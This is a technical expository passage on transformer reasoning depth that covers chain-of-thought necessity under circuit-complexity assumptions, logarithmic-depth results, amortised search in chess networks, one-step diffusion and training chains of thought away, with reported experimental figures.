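The theorems hold however the model was trained and whether or not people can read the chain. But they follow in a few lines from the observation about repeated passes, so they are of little use without knowing the ceiling. Nobody knows it for most tasks, including the mathematics benchmarks on which He and colleagues also erased chains. Depth implies that the tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input, but it doesn't determine how fast. With combining in pairs, the number of rounds need only grow like log *n*. He and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a transformer needs at least about *n*/log *n* written tokens for A5.

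### The assumption behind the A5 ceiling

The ceiling of 1/60 for A5 depends on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. The assumption means only that every constant-depth circuit fails on some inputs, while the ceiling means that such circuits do hardly better than chance on average. He and colleagues derive the second claim from the first by disguising inputs, building on a 2013 theorem by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola.

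Any series of shuffles *g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*n*</sub> can be turned into a completely random one by choosing random shuffles *h*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *h*<sub>*n*</sub> and replacing each *g*<sub>*i*</sub> with *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub><sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>*i*</sub> *h*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the product of the new series, every *h* in the middle is next to its own inverse and cancels. This leaves *h*<sub>0</sub><sup>−1</sup> *y* *h*<sub>*n*</sub>, where *y* is the product of the original series. Undoing the two shuffles at the ends gives *y*.

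Suppose some circuit were right on slightly more than 1/60 of random series. It would have the same success rate on disguised versions of any series, however hard. A larger circuit could run it on many disguised versions at once and compare the pattern of its answers with a stored pattern. Only the right answer would fit, because A5 has no simpler property, like odd and even, that could make a wrong one fit too. The larger circuit would then be right on every input and still have constant depth, so TC0 would equal NC1.

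The result from He and colleagues needs a slightly stronger form of the assumption than usual. It assumes that every constant-depth family of circuits fails at every input length beyond some point, whereas the usual form only requires failure at infinitely many lengths. Under the usual form, the ceiling of 1/60 would still hold at infinitely many lengths. The ceiling is conditional under both forms, and a constant-depth method for A5 would raise it to 1.

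### What small transformers learnt

He and his colleagues trained small transformers with two, four or eight layers on these products. Some learnt to write the running product after each element and then the answer. Others had to answer in one pass. In training, these were given the correct running product as a target at every position, which is about as much help as one can give without a chain.

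On A5, the models with a chain reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy dropped to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about what guessing among the group's 60 elements would give (0.0167). Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers also depended on their chains. At length 32, their accuracy was 71% to 80% with the chains and under 2% without them.

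Necessity predicts this for A5, but the models with chains also fell to 1/60 on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. A fall after the chain is erased therefore shows that a model relied on its chain, not that the task requires one.

The models without a chain could follow A5 only so far. The prefix they tracked, meaning the positions up to which they were at least 90% accurate throughout, levelled off as the inputs got longer:

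| Layers | Elements tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Eight layers are too few to do 109 multiplications one after another, so the networks must have combined elements in parallel. Two layers tracked eight elements, whereas combining them strictly in pairs would have covered only four.

He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write only some of the running products, such as every second or every fourth one. These models all stayed at 1/60, and only the complete chain worked. The researchers conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain of every second product also grows with the input. Each of its steps adds just two elements, and four layers can track about 30 in one pass, so a lack of depth can't explain the failure and the likely cause is training.

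Other results support the same conclusion. Models trained on the final answer alone, without the running products, stayed at the guessing rate even on Z60 with eight elements, which only requires adding eight numbers modulo 60. On A4 × Z5 at lengths 64 and 128, the one-pass models almost always narrowed the answer down to the correct set of four but then guessed among them, so they were right a quarter of the time. Counting moves without regard to order is enough to find the set, but telling its members apart also requires counts that adjust for earlier moves, much as with the flips and turns of three cups. A constant-depth circuit can do this counting, but training did not produce one.

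One-pass models did better on parity, solving it at lengths up to 256 in 15 of 18 training runs. In theory, models with constant precision can't solve parity for long enough inputs, but 16 bits are plenty for counting to 256.

Large models behaved similarly. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the A5 problem in words, as an object turning from one named orientation to another. The prompt included tables for every rotation used. With its chain, the 32-billion-weight model was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. With filler it scored about 1%, even on four rotations, which take four look-ups in those tables. The results for Z60 and A4 × Z5 were much the same. They had expected erasing the chain to barely reduce accuracy on those two, and report that they were wrong.

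### Depth that grows with the logarithm

Combining in pairs takes only log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds, so a transformer could do them all if it gained a few layers each time the input doubled. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough for A5 and for every other problem in which a machine with a fixed number of states reads a series of symbols.

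By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, 80 layers for 262,144 and 85 layers for a million. (For 32 and 80 layers, the paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 shuffles, which leaves out the rounding up.) So a network of a size that already exists could in principle track five cups through a million shuffles in one pass, even though the problem is maximally serial. The proof constructs suitable weights by hand and idealises attention, so it doesn't guarantee that training would find them.

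When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on A5, the length the models could handle doubled with roughly every 4.8 extra layers. Their fitted line gives about 31 elements for eight layers at 95% accuracy, compared with the 110 that He and colleagues measured under a looser standard. These figures depend on the training as well as the architecture.

Extra width helped far less. At six layers, doubling the width added only about seven elements. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a network with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input.

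They have a similar result for checking whether a path connects two points in a network. As with shortest routes, each round doubles the length of the paths the transformer has checked. By their count, 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers about 2.1 billion, which they call "practically unbounded". But the method also needs *n*<sup>3</sup> blank tokens as working space, and this limits it long before depth does. It needs about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10<sup>28</sup> for 2.1 billion.

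In this theory, adding log *n* layers therefore gives a transformer more computational power than writing log *n* tokens, which leaves it within TC0. A layer passes on a vector for every position, while a written token passes on one choice from the vocabulary. Looped models add layers by repeating a block of them. Transformers of logarithmic depth still cannot solve P-complete problems unless NC equals P.

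### Tasks of a fixed size

None of these theorems sets a bound for a particular large model on a task of fixed size. The ceiling from He and colleagues describes what happens as inputs grow while the depth and the size exponent stay fixed. There are about 13 million possible series of four A5 shuffles, so a large network could store every answer. For ten shuffles there are 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>, too many to store, but a network could instead combine the shuffles in pairs.

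Circuit evaluation has no known shortcut of this kind, and its steps can be counted more directly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) construct a transformer with 2*d* layers that evaluates any circuit of depth *d* written out in its input. A transformer with 100 layers can therefore evaluate a circuit 50 gates deep, whatever its width. School word problems with two to eight steps fit easily within that depth, so the constant-depth theorems don't explain why a model might need a chain of thought to solve them.

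In the blog post *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses TC0 as a rough model of neural networks. A reader asked why anyone should assume constant depth when each new model has more layers. Fortnow replied that it is "hard to match asymptotics with real-world implementations" and that shallow still means hundreds of layers.

### Help stored in the weights

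Fortnow's post also relates training to nonuniform circuits. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one efficient program can produce the circuit for every input length. A nonuniform family may have an unrelated circuit for each length, with useful built-in constants that would take enormous effort to find. Training is a long computation done in advance, and the weights it produces are constants of this kind. Fortnow used to regard nonuniformity as a technicality that rarely helped.

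Nobody knows how much such circuits can do. Fortnow notes that theorists cannot even rule out that nonuniform TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems far harder than any in P. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer can evaluate any constant-depth circuit supplied as "advice" along with the input, provided it has twice as many layers as the circuit.

Information stored in the weights would not get a fixed-depth network past the 1/60 ceiling on long A5 products, because the assumption behind that ceiling already covers nonuniform circuits. For other chains, it could remove most of the steps. A network with the factors of Rivest's LCS35 modulus in its weights, for example, could skip nearly all the squarings, but someone, or some training process, would have to find those factors first.

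## Training a network to give the result of a search at once

Training can also store the results of a search in a network's weights. A chess program normally examines thousands or millions of possible continuations before each move. Researchers can run this search in advance on many positions and train a network to predict the resulting evaluations, hoping that it will then evaluate new positions without searching.

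### Paying once for many answers

This is an example of amortised inference, which means training a network once so that it immediately gives results that a search or calculation would have to work out for each case. The work of training is spread over all the later cases, much as accountants amortise a machine by spreading its cost over the years of its use. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) traces the technique to a 2014 paper by Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman, who argued that people face many related questions and would waste effort by reasoning through each one from scratch.

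"Inference" here means working back from evidence to its likely causes, for example from symptoms to diseases. The exact answer is a probability distribution over the causes, which is often too complicated to calculate. A common substitute is to pick a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and adjust its centre and width step by step until it matches the exact answer as closely as possible. The adjustments have to be repeated for each new patient. Amortised inference instead trains a network to output the centre and width directly from the symptoms.

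The network's curve is usually a little worse than the one the adjustments would have found. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total error for a case into two parts:

KL(*q*<sub>net</sub> ‖ *p*) = KL(*q*<sub>best</sub> ‖ *p*) + [KL(*q*<sub>net</sub> ‖ *p*) − KL(*q*<sub>best</sub> ‖ *p*)]

Here *p* is the exact answer, *q*<sub>best</sub> is the best bell curve for this case, and *q*<sub>net</sub> is the network's curve. KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The first term on the right is the approximation gap, which arises because no bell curve fits *p* perfectly. The part in brackets is the amortisation gap, which is the accuracy lost by using one network to handle every case.

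Suppose the right answers for inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 4, and the network can only fit a straight line. The best line gives about −0.3, 1.7 and 3.7, so it is wrong at all three inputs, although each answer is easy to find separately. A network that could fit a suitable curve would have no amortisation gap. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which a network reads *n* data points and estimates how uncertain a prediction should be. If the network only averages the features it extracts from each point, part of its amortisation gap shrinks only like 1/*n*. If it also averages products of those features, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>.

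One can also start from the network's answer and improve it in a few steps. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on vision, therefore treats amortised and step-by-step inference as two ends of a continuum.

### Twenty-four years of chess search

Chess is a hard test of amortisation because stored answers help a network as little as they help a human player. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million positions from ten million games on the website Lichess. They used Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, to evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the player's chance of winning would take a single processor 8,864 days (about 24 years) to produce.

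They then trained transformers to predict these estimates from the board and the move. The largest had 270 million weights and 16 layers. To choose a move, it makes one forward pass for each legal move, usually about thirty, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The passes don't depend on one another, so together they have the serial depth of a single pass.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, in which it had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. In a tournament among programs, however, it finished well behind those that search:

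| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations a move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations a move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds for each board | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

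These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. The network is rated 412 points below its teacher, so it should get about 9% of the available score in games between them. It looks much stronger on the puzzles, presumably because a puzzle has one clearly best line, while a game contains dozens of chances to go wrong.

More layers helped up to a point. In smaller versions, all with the same number of weights, puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. If a lack of layers had been the main obstacle, going from 16 to 32 should have improved accuracy.

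### Why one network has two ratings

In blitz games against people on Lichess, the same network earned a rating of 2895, grandmaster level on that site. Against other programs on Lichess it earned 2299, and Ruoss and colleagues fixed their tournament scale to that figure. An Elo rating only compares players within one pool, so the gap of almost 600 points doesn't mean the network plays 600 points better against people.

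Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations but did not test them. First, most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so ratings in the two pools may be on different scales. Second, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more often than people do. Third, people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, so the network more often has to finish a won game against a program. It can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, because its training data gave every forced win the same value of 100%. It also has no memory of its previous moves, and it sometimes switches between winning plans without finishing the game.

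To limit the drifting, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked to have more than a 99% chance of winning. The results for this player, which is described as searchless, therefore involved a little search, but only in winning positions.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks. Online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls at which human grandmasters earn their titles.

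### When the labels pay for themselves

Judging about thirty moves for 50 milliseconds each takes roughly 1.5 seconds of search per board. If *n* is the number of labelled boards, *s* the cost of searching one board, *T* the cost of training and *c* the network's cost for one board, then the network has repaid its cost after *N* new boards:

*N* = (*ns* + *T*) / (*s* − *c*)

Even if training and running the network took no compute, *N* would equal *n*, so the network would have to replace a search on 530 million new boards to save as much compute as the labels took. At forty moves a game, that is about 13 million games.

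Training put about 41 billion examples through the network, and a training pass takes roughly three times as much computation as an ordinary one. With the same computation, the finished network could have chosen about four billion moves.

The comparison also overstates the network's savings, because Stockfish plays much better with 1.5 seconds of search than the network does. Stockfish needs far less time to play at the network's level, so the network saves less than 1.5 seconds per move and takes more moves to break even. Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow to be practical.

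Total compute is one reason to amortise, and the time available for each move is another. A player who has only a hundredth of a second for a move can't wait for a long search, however little compute it uses, but may be able to wait for a forward pass. The labels don't depend on one another, so 10,000 processors could produce them all in under a day.

### Chess networks in 2026

A better architecture has since produced stronger play with much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to the geometry of chess, so that a rook's square can easily draw on the squares a rook could reach. They trained a version with 191 million weights on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search.

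This network can choose a move in one pass by giving every legal move a probability. Playing this way, it was rated 2374 on a scale that fixes the earlier network at 2299, and it used about 1/56 as much computation. With one pass for each legal move, its rating was 2466. It solved 93.5% of the puzzles with a single pass and 97.2% with one pass per legal move, compared with 94.2% for the earlier network in the same test.

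Monroe and his co-authors also used the new network to guide the search in the full Leela engine. This made the engine more than 100 points stronger, and versions with the new network beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Search is therefore still useful in chess, and better judgement in a single pass makes each search more productive.

Miłosz and colleagues measured how well the one-pass version solves problems that require looking further ahead. They gave it positions with a forced checkmate and counted a position as solved only if every move it chose preserved the forced mate. The last column below roughly estimates how often it gets just the first move right, by dividing each score by the one above. This assumes that a correct first move leads to a typical position from the next shorter set.

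| Length of forced mate | Solved | First move found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer mates give more opportunities for a mistake, but the estimate suggests that this explains only part of the decline. The first move also becomes harder to find when the mate is further away.

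To improve the network, Miłosz and colleagues had it play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results. They also penalized it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength rose by 12 to 17 points, with a margin of error of about eight. Part of that gain may be luck, because they picked the best of many runs.

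The improvement came from positions where the original network had been close to choosing the right move. In 71% of the positions it got wrong, the original had ranked the right move second, and the retrained network corrected 29% of those. The retrained network corrected none of the 390 positions in which the original had given the right move a probability below 5%.

Puzzle scores can give a misleading picture of how well a network plays without search. In a comparison run, training the same network directly on puzzle solutions raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8%, by far the largest gain in the study, but made it 258 points weaker in games.

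A network of this kind is unlikely to match the result of a full search in every position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the work needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. A network small enough to run quickly could play perfectly on large boards only if its weights somehow held the results of that work. The proof doesn't rule out a table of all the answers for the standard board, but there are far too many positions to store.

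### Look-ahead inside the layers

A network that plays without an explicit search may still calculate ahead within its layers. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this in one of Leela's networks, which has 15 layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarise three tests on puzzles with a single best line:

- Jenner's team altered what the network represented on one square at a time. Altering the square where the player's next-but-one move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move.
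- Some attention heads carry information from that later square back to the square of the first move, and blocking this link made the network less likely to choose the right move.
- A simple classifier could read the player's later move from the network's hidden vectors.

These tests show that the network represents a move, a reply and a further move along one line, but not that it searches a large tree of alternatives as Stockfish does.

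Sandmann and colleagues then examined what move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, by switching off everything the later layers add. The network's rating was 609 after the first layer, 1082 after the eleventh, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 after the last. The early ratings may be too low, since the network was never trained to produce a move from those layers.

In many puzzles, the network had the right move at a middle layer but gave a different one as its final output. Sandmann and his co-authors collected 8,648 such cases and still found look-ahead in them with the same three tests. In 87% of the cases the right line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When they pushed the network's internal state away from safe play, it gave the right move in 71.7% of the cases. The network had apparently done enough steps to solve these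 puzzles and then overrode the result, so adding layers would not obviously help.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar failure in the network that Miłosz's team later retrained, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin's team traced the mistake to features that give too much weight to defending a pawn. They also found that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel rather than one at a time.

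Stronger play seems to rely more on later layers. Maia-3, the Chessformer project's network for imitating human players, takes the player's rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. For moves that attack a king and a queen at once, the attention heads that mattered were then on average 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer deeper, out of eight layers. But the shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one, so the length of the calculation doesn't explain it.

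### Fitting a whole table in one pass

Amortisation has worked better on a common task in statistics. A hospital might have a table of past patients' test results and whether they recovered, and want to predict whether new patients will recover. The usual approach is to fit a model to the table with many different settings and keep the best, which can take hours.

TabPFN, a transformer that Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, takes a whole table as input and predicts the missing outcomes in a forward pass, without any fitting to that table. The software usually averages several passes over rearranged versions of the table. On tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to beat a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. Version 2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000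 columns and matches a leading automatic system that takes four hours.

Hollmann's team trained the network on more than a hundred million artificial tables. Obtaining the right answers for training takes much less computation than in chess, because a program invents a rule and uses it to generate each table, so no search is needed. Anyone with a table of suitable size can then use the same trained network. The weakness is that its predictions depend on how well the invented rules resemble the real one.

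Companies also sell one-pass models for simpler decisions. He and colleagues discuss Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 for jobs such as routing messages to the right department. Jev returns a probability for every possible answer. On tasks like these the ceiling is probably 1, so a written chain of thought would add computation without improving accuracy.

### From hundreds of denoising steps to one

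A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it in each forward pass. Most of this chain of several hundred passes turned out to be unnecessary, even though each pass works on the result of the one before. Liu and colleagues note that image quality in one well-known model stopped improving at about 300 passes, and that models retrained to imitate the full process need only one to four, with little loss of quality.

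Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares their statistics with those of real images; lower scores are better. In 2024, Tianwei Yin and colleagues trained a one-step generator that scored 1.28 on images of 64 by 64 pixels, better than its teacher model, with a five-hundredth of the computation. On images of 256 by 256 pixels, an influential diffusion transformer from 2022 scored 2.27 with 250 steps. By December 2025, Zhengyang Geng and colleagues had reached 1.72 in a single pass, without a teacher model.

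One-step image generation is easier because the task has no single right answer. The generator doesn't have to turn a given patch of noise into the same picture as the slow model, as long as its pictures are equally convincing overall. A score that measures this would hardly change if the generator drew an impossible chess position. The success of one-step image generators is therefore weak evidence about tasks where every step must be correct.

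### Whether denoising steps add serial power

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the steps of a diffusion model add no serial power however many there are. If a diffusion model whose network has constant depth can solve a problem with high probability, then some constant-depth circuit can solve it too. They start from a result by Gen Li and Yuling Yan that limits how far the model's output can be from the ideal distribution after *T* steps:

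error ≤ *c* × (*d*(log *T*)<sup>3</sup>/*T* + *ε*√(log *T*))

Here *c* is a constant, and *d* is the intrinsic dimension of the set of solutions, roughly the number of independent ways in which a solution can vary. The term *ε* is the network's average error at its training task, which is to find the direction in which a noisy input becomes more like real data.

The formula does not depend on the length of the problem, so if *d* and *ε* stay small as the problem grows, one fixed number of steps brings the error below a half at every length. With *c* = 1, *d* = 10 and *ε* = 0, for example, 20,000 steps would always be enough. The whole computation therefore has constant depth. To remove the randomness, the proof takes a majority vote over many copies. Some choice of random numbers makes the vote right on every input of a given length, but finding it may take exponential time, so the circuits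 are nonuniform.

The theorem needs three main conditions:

- One pass of the network has constant depth.
- Training has made the network accurate at denoising, on problems of every length.
- The intrinsic dimension of the solutions does not grow with the problem.

He and colleagues seem to disagree. They argue that a model with a fixed number of denoising steps stays under the ceiling, but that the steps act as a chain of thought if their number grows with the input. Later passes can then build on each draft as they would on a written token. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) takes the same view of the fixed case, treating a diffusion language model with a constant number of shallow rounds as a constant-depth computation.

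The theorem's second condition, that the model denoises accurately, resolves the conflict. Suppose a diffusion model computes the running products of *n* shuffles of five cups, filling in one product per step. After *n* steps it has the right answer, as a model with a written chain would. But the shuffles in the input already determine every product, so a perfect denoiser would fill in the last one correctly in its first pass. This model can't determine the last product until it has worked out the others, so it is a poor denoiser in the theorem's sense, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Liu and his co-authors acknowledge that a network that does not denoise accurately could in principle use its steps to carry out any computation.

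Extra steps can add serial power when each draft contains intermediate results that the next pass needs, but they add nothing when they only refine an answer that the network could already approximate in a few passes.

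## Training a written chain of thought away

Erasing a model's written chain of thought can reduce its accuracy to chance, as it did in experiments by He and colleagues, but the right training can sometimes make the chain unnecessary. Internalisation means retraining a model to produce, in fewer passes, the answer it used to reach through a written chain, much as practice lets an adult add 4 and 3 without counting.

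### Deleting the chain a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, 2024) start with a model that has learnt to write out its working, then shorten the working in the training examples. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. The model writes every number backwards, units first, which makes the digits easier to predict.

| Tokens deleted | Working in the training example | Answer |
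|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | – | 8 0 4 |

If *x* is the question, *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*m*</sub> the working and *y* the answer, then after *s* deletions training minimises

−log *P*(*y*, *z*<sub>*s*+1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*m*</sub> | *x*)

Training maximizes the probability of the rest of the working and the answer, given only the question. The model can no longer read the first *s* tokens of the working, so it must compute whatever it needed from them in its layers.

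Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens on each pass through the training data. Because each deletion changes the task abruptly, they took two precautions. They reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, because it bases each adjustment partly on earlier ones. They also deleted a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, to prepare the model for the next stage. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy collapsed permanently when they left out either precaution. Deleting 16 tokens at a time also failed.

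The table compares their method with direct training, which gives the same model only questions and answers. GPT-2 Small is an old language model with 12 layers. The school problems come from GSM8K.

| Task | Model | Full chain | Direct training | Chain trained away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 1% | 95% |
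| 7-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| School mathematics | GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| School mathematics | Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| School mathematics | Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

When multiplying two nine-digit numbers, the retrained model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote a chain of 246 tokens. Twelve layers can be enough because multiplication is in TC0. The model also makes 17 or 18 passes, one for each digit of the answer, and because it writes the units digit first, later passes can make some use of the digits already written. With 11-digit numbers, training could not remove the whole chain, but partway through the deletions the model was right more than 70% of the time and four times as fast as with the full chain.

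On school mathematics, Mistral 7B kept less than half of the accuracy gained from the chain of thought, and Phi-3 kept almost none. These problems take only two to eight steps, so a lack of layers is an unlikely explanation. Multiplication always follows the same procedure, but each word problem needs its own series of operations, which is probably harder to train into the weights.

### Counters and cups

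Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a stricter definition. Let *h*<sub>θ</sub> be a network with weights θ, and let *P*(*h*<sub>θ</sub>) be a slow system that runs this network many times, for example to write a chain and then an answer. A network of the same design with different weights θ′ internalises the slow system if it is faster on every input and

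*h*<sub>θ′</sub>(*x*) = *P*(*h*<sub>θ</sub>)(*x*) for every input *x*

A network that meets this condition has found an exact shortcut. A looser version requires only that the two systems have nearly the same average error on inputs of a given kind. Most experiments, including their own, test only the looser version.

They tested counters and shuffles of three cups. A counter modulo *n* adds up a series of numbers, each from 0 to *n* − 1, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*, as a clock does with hours. The chain lists the remainder after each step, and the series had 15, 20 or 25 steps. For each setting they trained 30 four-layer transformers, and counted a run as successful if the final answer was right more than 95% of the time.

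Training with the full chain worked well, but direct training failed even on small counters. Deleting the chain starting from its first step often succeeded, for both the cups and the counters. A run usually either learnt the task or did no better than guessing. In one comparison, on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, about a third of the runs succeeded. These runs can't have memorised the answers, because even the counter modulo 3 has about 850 billion possible series of 25 numbers, and each run used only 6.4 million.

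Some single-layer networks also succeeded. One layer can't do 25 additions one after another, so these networks must have combined the numbers in parallel.

Tsilivis and colleagues then compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers that had roughly the same number of weights, so the shallower ones were wider. On a 25-step counter modulo 7, the wide networks succeeded more often. The 25-layer networks did poorly, even though they had enough layers to compute each step in a separate one. Evidently, networks learn more easily to compute these steps in parallel within a layer than one after another across layers.

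Counters with a prime *n* were the hardest. Those modulo 11 and 13 succeeded less often than those modulo 14, 15 and 16, and extra width helped them less. The researchers suspect this has to do with how compactly a network can represent a counter. A remainder modulo 12 follows from the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4, so two small counters can replace one large one. They prove that a transformer can run a counter for *T* steps with about log *T* layers and a width proportional to the sum of the prime-power factors of *n*. This sum is 3 + 4 = 7 for 12, but 11 for 11. The conjecture doesn't explain why the counter modulo 16 was easier than the one modulo 13. The only prime-power factor of 16 is 16 itself, so that counter should have been harder, unless it has a more compact form than the one in the proof.

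### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

In all these results, the test series resembled the training series. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the models on series in which larger numbers were more common. For the counter modulo 3, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 were equally common in training but made up 4%, 32% and 64% of these series. Models that wrote the full chain did almost as well as before, but the retrained models were far less likely to pass. In the runs that the researchers followed stage by stage, accuracy on these series fell as the chain got shorter. Extra layers helped on the counter modulo 2 but not on those modulo 3 or 5.

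A model that writes each running remainder adds only two small numbers at a time, and every combination appears many times in its training data. Without the chain, it must handle all 25 numbers at once. In training, their total averages 25 and exceeds 37 in only about one series in a thousand, but in the test it averages 40. A network that adds up all the numbers and has learnt the remainder for each familiar total would have had very few training examples with totals that large. The researchers similarly suggest that the small network inside a layer has trouble learning the larger operation reliably from evenly mixed series.

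These networks had learnt a shortcut that was at least partly spurious, and a test on familiar inputs did not reveal it. They had therefore not internalised the chain by the strict definition.

### Learning a hidden parity

Direct training can fail even when the finished network can manage without the chain. Parity with hidden positions shows how. The input is a row of *d* random bits, and the answer is the parity of *k* of them, but the learner doesn't know which *k*. Once it knows the positions, it can find the answer with one round of counting.

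Finding the positions is the hard part. A guess with a single wrong position agrees with the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner with 11 of 12 positions right gets no sign that it is close. With 25 bits, 12 of which matter, there are 5.2 million possible sets of positions. Someone with error-free examples could find the right set by solving equations, but neural networks learn by making many small adjustments, and they need some sign of which adjustments help.

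A chain supplies the signal by introducing one unknown position at a time. Its first token is the parity of one relevant bit, which is the bit itself, so the learner only has to find which input it matches. The second token is the parity of that bit and another relevant bit, and each later token adds one more. The learner therefore does 12 searches through 25 positions instead of one search through millions of sets.

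Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the parity this way and then learn to compute it without writing the chain. After training on full chains, the model trains in stages, each of which removes one more token from the beginning of the chain. At every stage, the model already adds up the relevant bits found so far and needs to include only one more. With high probability, the trained model gives the right answer in one pass for every possible input, and the training time grows only polynomially with *d*.

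The proof simplifies attention and rounds the weights after each stage. It also builds in the function that turns a sum into "odd" or "even", so training only has to find the right positions. In the experiments, the networks had to learn that function too. The researchers think this is the main reason the networks lost accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, while the theorem guarantees correct answers on all inputs.

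Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove a similar result for transformers with several layers. Their chain gives the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on, as in the pairwise method for combining shuffles. Each stage of training deletes one level, about half of the remaining chain, so training needs log<sub>2</sub> *k* stages instead of *k* − 1. Each layer learns to compute one level. In an experiment with 30 bits, 16 of them relevant, a four-layer network of this kind reached 100% accuracy after four stages.

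The model in this proof also has much of the solution built in. Fixed gates assign each layer its level, and a special mask lets each position use information only from lower levels. An ordinary transformer would have to learn this arrangement during training.

### Why the limits on one pass still hold

The tasks above can all be solved at constant depth, because counters, parity and shuffles of three cups have exact shortcuts that a shallow network could learn. A one-layer network that replaces 25 steps is therefore consistent with the limit on five cups, which is that no network of fixed depth does better than guessing on long series of shuffles if TC0 and NC1 differ.

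The theory implies only that a given network must fail once the series of shuffles is long enough, however gradually training removes the written chain of thought. Tsilivis and colleagues did not test five cups, but success there would not have contradicted the theory, because their series were short. Combining 25 shuffles in pairs takes only five rounds, and the four-layer models of He and colleagues tracked about 30 five-cup shuffles in one pass.

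### Training on the answers of slower methods

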